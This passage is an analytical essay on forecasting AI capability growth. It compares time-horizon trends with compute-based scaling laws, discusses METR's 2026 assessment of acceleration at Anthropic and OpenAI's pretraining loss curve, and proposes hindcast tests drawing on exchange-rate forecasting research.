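of the change in growth. Six months after the break, p is 0.25 and the line has picked up only 16% of the change. After a year it has picked up half, and after 18 months 84%. A one-year window would catch up in half the time. But it would contain half as many models over half the span, which makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large.

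Refitting can't show how long the new pace will last. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Even a forecaster who knew that the horizon was now doubling every four months couldn't tell from the data so far whether that pace would last one more year or three. Over the next three years, the horizon would grow 512-fold if the pace held, but 86-fold if it returned to a doubling every seven months after the first year.

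A trend can also fail within months of a careful fit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* follows an earlier forecast by the same researchers, who used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict the length of task that models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers can draw a steeper line that includes Astra, but they can't use it to determine whether the next model will make another such jump.

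## The acceleration of 2026 as a test of compute-based laws

If capability growth is proportional to compute growth, capability should not speed up unless compute does. Two companies released evidence on this in 2026. Anthropic let METR compare its training compute with its models' scores, and METR concluded that the scores were rising about twice as fast as before, although training compute was not growing any faster. OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which had begun to fall about seven times as fast as before. Neither company published the compute used for each model, so outsiders can test the laws only indirectly.

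### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. A list that Zvi quotes from the assessment shows that METR had unusually wide access, including to scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms.

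In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on METR's word. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

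The main public evidence of the acceleration is METR's estimate that the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also mentions METR's caveats that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Overall, METR judges that progress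 on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. It guesses that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If growth rose to 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so without that use of AI the rate would now be about 1.2 times the old one.

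The public evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

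### What steady compute growth leaves unexplained

In Whitfill's proportional law, growth in the time horizon equals a constant times growth in compute, so the law predicts no acceleration when compute growth stays the same. If AECI points behave like the logarithm of the horizon, the law predicts a ratio of 1.0, which is below the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5.

However, the law covers a laboratory's total research and development compute, while METR's statement covers only training. Anthropic could have expanded its experiments faster than its training runs. In the earlier example, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so the growth rates, in natural logarithms, add up to 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast with the same elasticity, the sum has to rise to 4.72. Training compute still contributes 1.39, so algorithms would have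 to contribute 3.34, which is a 28-fold improvement every year. Even a 1.5-fold acceleration would require algorithms to improve tenfold a year.

If experimental compute alone caused that improvement, it would have to grow nearly 70-fold a year in the long run, and even faster at first, because new experiments take time to improve algorithms. A laboratory could briefly achieve such growth by moving chips from training to experiments, but not if experiments already use most of the chips, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. A law with compute as its only input can therefore explain the new pace only if the elasticity rose, and it doesn't explain why that would happen.

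Whitfill and colleagues limited their model to the period before AI systems themselves drive an acceleration, so METR's finding may lie outside its range. This limit is a better defense of their theory than of their forecast, because their dates for one-month tasks extended into the 2030s and METR places the change of pace in October 2025, a month before they published.

A model that includes AI labour as an input can reproduce the new pace. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, feedback from AI labour makes effective compute grow 2.3 times as fast in the long run, or 1.4 times as fast if AI only doubles engineers' productivity. METR's figure of 1.9 lies between these values, but this is a weak test because both depend on how much one trusts Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity.

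The finding does not mean that a compute slowdown would now be harmless. AI research assistants also run on chips, so with fewer chips Anthropic would have fewer assistants as well as fewer experiments.

### One speed-up or two

One explanation of the AECI result gives AI labour a much smaller role. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist compared each company's best models separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the second change, one might expect the industry's best score to have sped up twice, to about four times its original pace, but it has not. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

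Data for the whole industry fit this reasonably well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a single 90% acceleration in the best ECI score, in April 2024. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR reported in a research note of 5 December 2026 that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026.

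But Anthropic was already benefiting from reinforcement learning before October 2025. Its AECI scores rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, with almost no change in pretraining loss. The late-arrival explanation therefore works only if Anthropic expanded its use of reinforcement learning late, which outsiders can't check without its training data. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits METR's chart. Under that fit, a larger model explains part of the gain, and the remaining acceleration is smaller.

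The two explanations for the acceleration lead to different forecasts. A company can adopt reinforcement learning on a large scale only once, so under that explanation the slope would change once and then stay constant. AI labour could keep raising the slope as the models improve. A law based only on total compute would not have predicted the change in either case.

### A loss curve that bends the wrong way

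OpenAI's loss record, from 22 November 2026, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of the company's internal code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to these losses for METR, with a change of slope in February 2026. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10.

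A steeper fall is surprising because steady growth in compute should make the fall in loss slow down. With the Chinchilla exponent, the scaling law is

L − E = K · (A · C)^(−0.15)

where L is the loss, E is its floor, K is a constant and A · C is effective compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by 31% a year. Suppose the loss starts at 0.91 and the floor is 0.5. The loss then falls by 0.13 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third. Each year removes the same share of a smaller gap.

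OpenAI's loss did the opposite, and hardly moved for three years before it dropped. Differentiating the formula shows how fast effective compute has to grow at any point to produce a given fall:

growth rate of A · C = (yearly fall in loss) / (0.15 · (L − E))

If the floor is 0.5 and the loss is 0.90, effective compute must grow only 1.4-fold a year for the loss to fall at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but 13-fold a year for it to fall at the new rate of 0.156. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate, the required growth rises to 55-fold a year by the time the loss reaches 0.76, because the loss is then closer to the floor.

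### The unknown floor

How much progress the drop represents depends on E. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes an increase in effective compute of

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.15)

The table gives the result for three possible floors. The last column gives the result for each floor after a further fall to 0.69, the middle of the range where OpenAI expects the next transformative capabilities.

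| Floor E | Effective compute for 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute for 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7x | 3x |
| 0.5 | 21x | 8x |
| 0.6 | 82x | 46x |

An uncertainty of 0.3 in the floor makes the first answer uncertain by a factor of 12. The exponent also matters. With a floor of 0.5, the 21-fold increase becomes 95-fold if the exponent is 0.10 and 10-fold if it is 0.20. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.15 using different text and a 2022 training recipe, so the exponent for OpenAI's code is a guess.

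Still, none of the three figures in the first column is large for the period it covers. GPT-4 came out about three and a half years before OpenAI's latest models. If effective compute had grown twelvefold a year, it would have increased about 6,000-fold in that time. An 82-fold increase requires only 3.5-fold growth a year, and a 7-fold increase requires 1.7-fold. OpenAI's loss has therefore fallen less since GPT-4 than the usual growth rates would suggest, even with the sharp drop in 2026.

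This makes it plausible that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about six months, which was long enough for a large training run on chips that OpenAI had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the best explanation so far.

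OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote, attributing the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Anthropic's loss curve also supports the catch-up explanation. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, but that the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

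If that account is right, the scaling law could have held throughout. A time trend fitted to OpenAI's losses up to 2025 would not have predicted the drop, but a forecaster who knew a much larger pretraining run was coming would have expected one. The size of the drop the law predicts depends on the compute used for each model, which OpenAI has not published.

### Doubts about the measurement

Some of the bend might come from how OpenAI measures loss. The company reports average loss per token. Zvi notes that it changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this.

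Correcting for a change of tokenizer could shift the results by as much as several years of the old trend. The loss for a whole file is the number of tokens multiplied by the average loss per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will show an average loss about 5% higher, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. Real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could then disappear from the chart, making the years before 2026 look too flat. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a fall in loss in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Measuring loss per byte of text avoids the problem, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested it for comparisons between companies.

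Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but concedes that the held-out sample is small. A small sample does less harm here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together. The sample also consists entirely of OpenAI's code, which is a bigger risk. If newer models were trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, their losses on this sample would fall faster than their losses on ordinary prose.

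With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company's model also scored well below 0.9, the low losses are less likely to come from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data. But this is only one model, and Microsoft may also have trained heavily on code.

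### Equal loss and unequal capability

Even a perfect law for pretraining loss would have missed most of what happened to OpenAI's models between 2024 and 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, made this point on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, which had proposed limits on AI development based partly on loss. The comparison also used OpenAI's published losses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report these figures:

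| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

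The main difference between GPT-4o and the o1 and o3 models is reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to use its knowledge over a long chain of reasoning. It doesn't get better at predicting the next token of someone else's code, so its pretraining loss stays the same.

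Older scaling laws had no separate term for this kind of training because developers did so little of it. In Haavelmo's terms, its potential influence was large but its factual influence was close to zero. A simple law with both inputs would be

capability = a + b · ln P + c · ln R

where P is pretraining compute, R is compute for reinforcement learning, and a, b and c are constants. Suppose R starts at 1% of P and rises until it equals P. It has then grown a hundredfold relative to P, while total compute has only doubled relative to P. A law in total compute would credit the model with one extra doubling, when one of its inputs has had more than six.

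Such growth has to end, because once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the budget, it can grow no faster than the budget does. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* therefore argues that the effect may be a one-time boost that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. For the same reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecast in early 2026 that growth in the horizon would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the best ECI scores were still on or above their faster trend, so the slowdown had not begun, although the forecast also covers 2027.

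Pretraining may have kept the trend going. In its December note, METR suggests that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. Benchmark scores could then rise quickly while the loss barely moves, as happened up to 2025. METR offers this only as a possible explanation of why the loss curve bends in 2026 and the capability indices do not. If it is correct, the nearly straight line on the ECI since 2024 covers two periods, the first with progress mostly from reinforcement learning and the second with a much larger contribution from pretraining. A forecaster who extended the line would have done better than one who relied on either input alone, though there was no guarantee that progress from pretraining would pick up as progress from reinforcement learning slowed.

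### Whether effective compute rescues the law

Faster algorithmic progress, some of it made with AI's help, could reconcile the compute law with the acceleration of 2026. Effective compute, A · C, would have accelerated even though training compute, C, did not. But researchers usually estimate A, the contribution of algorithmic progress, as the residual that compute does not explain. If scores rise twice as fast as expected, the estimate of A rises enough to match them. With A estimated this way, the law fits any scores, so it can't predict them.

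Kaplan's figures show that even this adjustment has limits. If a model's performance depended only on A · C, every good measure of performance would rank models in the same order. But GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and still scores 12 points below it on the AECI, and no values of A · C for the two models can produce both results. A defender of the law could use one multiplier for pretraining and another for everything after it, but the law would then have two inputs, and a forecaster would have to predict both.

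The residual also includes errors in compute estimates. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that outside estimates have typically been too high. If an outsider assumed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that used 10²⁶, they would underestimate its algorithmic efficiency by a factor of five. An error that grew from one year to the next would also distort the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

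To make the law testable, researchers have to measure A without using the scores they want to explain. The direct way is to train models with old and new recipes, using the same compute, and compare the results. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

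If the two savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year for all of training. The experiments don't rule out the higher figure, because they leave out reinforcement learning, unpublished methods and any saving that appears only in large runs. But people outside the laboratories have directly measured only a small part of it.

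When savings grow with scale, even a direct measurement of them depends on the size of the models being compared. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies compare their latest recipe with the previous one every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so these comparisons should mostly avoid the problem. Davidson asks companies to publish them.

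Anthropic has records of its algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which METR saw before the company redacted the public report. For the effective-compute law to hold at the growth rates used above, this efficiency must have risen about 28-fold a year since October 2025. If the records show a rise close to threefold a year, either the elasticity has changed or the law is missing an input, and calling the difference algorithmic progress would hide that.

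## How to test a structural forecast across a change in growth

A forecaster who predicts AI performance from compute has to choose a scaling law and estimate how much compute developers will use. If the forecast fails, the law could still be right, because the error may have come from the compute estimate. But if the law is wrong, the forecast can mislead even when the compute estimate is accurate.

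### Separating the law from the guess

In logarithms, the total error is the sum of two parts:

forecast − outcome = (law with assumed inputs − law with true inputs) + (law with true inputs − outcome)

The first bracket is the input error. The second combines the law's own error, random shocks, and mistakes in measuring the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to keep growing fourfold a year and uses a scaling law with an elasticity of 0.86, the value that fits if compute explains all past growth in the time horizon. The forecaster predicts that the horizon will grow 11-fold in two years. But compute only doubles each year, and the true elasticity is 0.50, with the rest of the growth coming from other sources, so the horizon grows 5.4-fold. The forecast is too high by a factor of 2. With the true compute, the same law would have predicted 3.3-fold growth, which is too low.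 The wrong compute assumption raised the forecast by a factor of 3.3 and the wrong law lowered it by a factor of 1.6, so the two errors partly cancelled.

An unconditional forecast uses assumed inputs, while a conditional forecast uses the inputs that actually occurred, so none of its error comes from wrong inputs. In a conditional hindcast, the forecaster fits the scaling law to data from before a change in growth, supplies the actual inputs from after it, and compares the predicted performance with the actual performance.

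This gives the law an advantage over a time trend, because no one knows future inputs. The advantage doesn't matter when the aim is to test the law, but a forecaster deciding which method to rely on next year should compare the trend with the law's unconditional forecasts. Lafond and colleagues, who tested Wright's law conditionally, consider Moore's law just as good and more convenient if business continues as usual. They recommend Wright's law for estimating the effect of a policy, provided that production really does lower costs.

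### The compute forecast of 2018

The growth of training compute shows how large the first bracket can be. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used to train prominent AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself to play Go.

OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years. Start-ups were designing AI chips, and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But OpenAI added that past trends can't show how long a trend will last.

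Growth in training compute soon slowed. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) dates the change to around 2018 and estimates that frontier compute has since grown about 4.2-fold a year. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run would have reached about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4,000 times less. With that compute forecast, even a correct law with an elasticity of 0.5 would have predicted a time horizon 65 times too long.

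Forecasters could have seen the problem by working out the cost. Only weeks later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable. If chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, which is close to their recent rate, the hardware for the largest run would have become almost eight times as expensive every year. Starting from $5 million, its cost would have taken up the world's entire hardware budget within six years.

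The size of the slowdown also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master out of its preferred estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers estimated growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year, so the slowdown looks sharper. Among all notable models, not only the largest, compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, and Epoch AI found no break in the trend that reliably improved the fit.

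Epoch AI also checked its growth rates against later models. Projecting forward from GPT-3's compute at fourfold a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release, half the estimate for GPT-4. But the fourfold rate came from data that included GPT-4. Data up to June 2020 give growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. A forecaster at the time could therefore have predicted from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range for a date less than three years away.

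Growth in training compute may slow again. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If both rates continued, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest training runs would roughly double each year, unless the runs lasted longer.

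### When a true cause makes a worse forecast

Even with perfect knowledge of future compute, a causal law can lose to a time trend. Let horizon growth be b · r + k, where b is the elasticity, r is compute growth and k is growth from other sources. Compute growth then changes from r₁ to r₂. Both methods match the old growth rate, so they differ only in how they treat the change. The trend ignores it and is wrong each year by

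b · (r₁ − r₂)

A law with an estimated elasticity of b̂ adjusts for the change and is wrong by

(b − b̂) · (r₁ − r₂)

The law is closer only if b̂ lies between zero and 2b, however large or small the change in compute.

Suppose b is 0.25 but the forecaster uses 0.86, making the mistake Nordhaus described. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon grows 21-fold in three years. The trend predicts 35-fold growth, which is too high by a factor of 1.7, and the law predicts sixfold growth, which is too low by a factor of 3.5. The law corrects far too much for the slowdown, even though compute does cause capability in this example.

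Economists had a similar disappointment with exchange rates. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three models that explained exchange rates by causes such as money supplies, national incomes and interest rates. They used the models to forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies, up to a year ahead, from late 1976 to mid-1981. They re-estimated the models every month and supplied the true future values of the inputs. They compared the forecasts with those of a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

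In Meese and Rogoff's main comparison, none of the three models had a smaller typical error than the random walk. In a version that replaced money supplies with price levels, the models' year-ahead forecasts for the mark were typically off by 15% to 18%, against 13% for the random walk. Other versions beat the random walk only in scattered cases. With past inflation as the measure of expected inflation, one model did so for the mark at one month, the yen at six months and the basket at six and twelve months, but the margin was small except for the basket at twelve months. Adding a time trend, by letting the random walk drift at its past average rate, improved its forecasts slightly for the pound at longer horizons but made them much worse for the yen.

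Sampling error could have explained the failure, since the models had only a few years of data. Feedback from exchange rates to the inputs could also have distorted the coefficients. Meese and Rogoff checked both explanations in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* by taking coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still forecast worse than the benchmark at horizons under a year. The remaining explanations are that the models omitted relations or got them wrong, or that the relations had shifted with the oil shocks and new economic policies.

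### How far the exchange-rate result applies to AI

Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, reply that losing to a random walk is weak evidence against these models, because the models themselves imply that exchange rates behave almost like one. An exchange rate depends mostly on what traders expect over the coming years, much as a share price does. Let x be a cause such as the money supply, and suppose that half of each change in x carries over into the next period. If the present has a weight of 1 − δ and expectations have a weight of δ, then

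next change in exchange rate = 0.5 · (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.5δ) · (last change in x) + 1/(1 − 0.5δ) · (new shock to x)

At δ = 0.95, the multiplier is about 0.05 on the last change in x, which is known, and about 1.9 on the new shock, which no one can predict. Even a forecaster with exactly the right model could therefore predict almost none of the movement.

If a compute law forecasts less accurately than a trend, people's expectations of later models can't explain the failure, because an AI model's test score does not depend on those expectations.

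Engel and colleagues also object to using true inputs, and this objection does apply to AI. They point out that rearranging a model's equations can make its conditional forecasts look arbitrarily better or worse, because it changes which quantities count as inputs. Some inputs nearly contain the answer, and effective compute is an extreme example when researchers infer it from the benchmark scores they want to forecast.

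Engel and colleagues suggest judging exchange-rate models partly by how well they fit past data. Rogoff, in a published comment, recalls that he and Meese avoided such tests because a good fit can hide unstable parameters and errors in the model. The models did better when Engel and colleagues pooled many countries and forecast four years ahead, consistently beating the random walk, though the team warns that this success could be fleeting.

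Meese and Rogoff may also have tested their models in an unfavourable period. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a model of this kind fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s and that its fit has improved almost continuously since. They attribute the improvement to better monetary policy, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. If they are right, Meese and Rogoff's result was specific to one policy regime, and a compute law could likewise fail in one growth regime and hold in another.

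### Forecasts after an unexpected shift

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a general theory of such failures. A model that leaves out a cause still forecasts correctly on average while that cause stays near its usual level, because the model's constant absorbs the effect. Serious failures come mainly from shifts in an average that the model treats as fixed. After such a shift, forecasts keep missing in the same direction, even if the model was exactly right beforehand. Causal variables are therefore certain to forecast better than non-causal ones only if the model matches the real process or the process never shifts.

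Suppose a capability index follows pretraining compute exactly until a new training method adds 10 points to every model's score. From then on, the compute law's forecasts are 10 points too low. A forecaster who knows nothing about compute and adds the usual yearly gain to the latest score misses the jump once, then forecasts accurately again.

A forecaster can give the compute law the same advantage by adding its latest error to its next forecast, which is called intercept correction. This also adds noise, because the latest error includes the measurement error in the latest score. If the shift is J points and each score has a standard error of s, the expected squared error is J² + s² without the correction and 2s² with it, so the correction helps if J is larger than s. When s is 2 points, the correction makes forecasts much better after a 10-point shift but worse after a 1-point shift.

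Forecasts of the British economy after 2008 illustrate both cases. One standard model produced some of the worst forecasts of output during the recession, but the same coefficients produced some of the best when forecasters used them in a version of the model that follows recent changes. Unemployment was easy to forecast in the same years, and similar corrections did not improve those forecasts.

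Intercept correction helps less when the slope changes. If horizon growth has slowed by 0.3 a year in natural logs, a corrected forecast starts at the right level, but its log error still grows by 0.3 a year. The error is small after three months but reaches a factor of 2.5 after three years.

Combining forecasts is another common remedy. Meese and Rogoff tried it for one-month forecasts, but combining all seven of their methods never beat the random walk. Some pairs of methods did, but no pair beat it for more than one exchange rate.

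The case for combining the two forecasts is stronger in a compute slowdown, where they form the upper and lower ends of a range. Over three years, the trend predicts 35-fold growth and the compute law predicts sixfold growth. Averaging their logarithms gives about 14.5-fold growth, the same as a compute law with half the elasticity (0.43). This average is more accurate than the trend if the true elasticity is above 0.21, whereas the full compute law is more accurate than the trend only above 0.43. If actual growth falls between the two forecasts, the average is off by a factor of 2.4 at most, while either forecast alone could be off by a factor of 6.

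### Tests to run across a break

Before growth changes, the forecaster writes down the equation and its constants, how to measure the inputs and the outcome, and how large an error would count as failure. Whitfill and colleagues come close to this with their proportional law and a web tool that converts any path of compute into a forecast, so anyone can later enter the compute that OpenAI really used. But their law does not cover a software-only singularity, and unless they specify how to recognise one, the law's defenders could use this exemption to excuse any failure.

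The measure of performance has to stay the same too. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use during a test changes both its measured capability and the apparent pace of progress. If testers raise the limit after the growth rate changes, they may mistake the effect of the higher limit for faster progress.

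Fixing the law in advance stops forecasters from adjusting it to fit the answer. It does nothing to make the law true.

**Hindcast across the break.** The forecaster supplies the true inputs and compares the law with a time trend fitted to the same early data. The date of the break should come from the compute record, because a search through the performance data can find a break in pure noise. A simple score, again in logarithms, is

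share = (trend − outcome) / (trend − law)

The share is 0 if the trend was right and 1 if the law was right. If the trend predicts that the horizon will grow 35-fold, the law predicts 6-fold, and it actually grows 14-fold, the share is about half. This suggests that the true elasticity is about half the assumed one.

A large miss rules out the law with those constants, provided that the compute figures are correct, but it doesn't show which part of the law failed. An accurate forecast can be luck, since staff, data and training methods may all change along with compute. The test is more precise if growth was uneven before the break. In Lafond and colleagues' formula, the part of the expected squared error that comes from misjudging the elasticity is halved, compared with steady growth, when the standard deviation of the input's yearly growth equals its mean.

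**Check that the parameters are stable.** A change in compute growth breaks the collinearity between compute and time. If horizon growth was g₁ before the break and g₂ after it, then

b = (g₁ − g₂) / (r₁ − r₂)

and k follows from either period. Suppose compute growth falls from 1.39 to 0.69 a year and horizon growth falls from 1.19 to 0.89. Then b is 0.43 and k is 0.59. However, two periods are only enough to calculate two unknowns, so some b and k will fit any pair of growth rates. A third period is needed to test them. If compute growth recovers to threefold a year, a rate of 1.10, horizon growth should rise to 1.06. A clear departure from that figure would show that b or k had changed, but not why.

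Researchers can check b sooner by comparing models of different sizes within one family, before and after the break. Whitfill and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models, and researchers need to repeat that comparison on models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

**Compare developers whose compute grew at different rates.** If two laboratories benefit equally from shared ideas, k is the same for both and cancels out:

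g(A) − g(B) = b · (r(A) − r(B))

We can compare AI labs whose compute spending grows at different rates, much as the wartime production records allowed comparisons between products. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both pay similar prices for compute and the elasticity of horizon with respect to compute is 0.5, the natural log of Anthropic's horizon should grow by 0.14 a year more than OpenAI's.

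A clear difference in the predicted direction would count against the idea that all progress depends only on the passage of time. It wouldn't prove that compute was responsible, because better researchers may both improve a laboratory's models and attract more money for chips. Laboratories also copy one another, which shrinks the difference. Estimates of each laboratory's compute are uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its compute capacity over time. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use part of their parent companies' chips, and outsiders have to estimate how much.

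Researchers can retrain an old recipe alongside a new one, each with a small and a large amount of compute. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute raises the old recipe's horizon from 5 minutes to 50 and the new recipe's from 20 minutes to 200. Both recipes then have an elasticity of 0.5, and switching to the new one raises the horizon as much as 16 times more compute would, at either scale. If the new recipe instead reached 400 minutes, its elasticity would be 0.65, and no single compute multiplier would describe the algorithmic improvement at both scales.

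All four models can be trained in the same month, so the passage of time can't explain the differences between them. Of the five tests, only this one changes compute deliberately. But it can't show how laboratories would respond to a shortage of chips, or how much algorithmic research would slow down. The experiments published so far also used far less compute than frontier models.

### How long a result takes

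Even a well-designed hindcast can't separate the forecasts until they have had time to diverge. If compute growth halves and compute explains all past progress, the trend and the compute law diverge by 0.59 a year in the natural logarithm of the horizon. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a width of 2.58 on the same scale. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.66, slightly more than a year of divergence.

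With n independent measurements, each with a standard error of s, and forecasts that diverge by d a year, the gap reaches two standard errors after

2 · s / (d · √n) years

One model with an uncertainty like that of Opus 4.6 therefore takes about 2.2 years, and four independent measurements take about 1.1.

If two forecasts differ by two standard errors and one is exactly right, the measurement has only about an even chance of ruling out the other at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which takes 3.1 years to reach with one model and 1.6 years with four. Research also responds to a compute slowdown with a delay, which could add 5 to 10 months.

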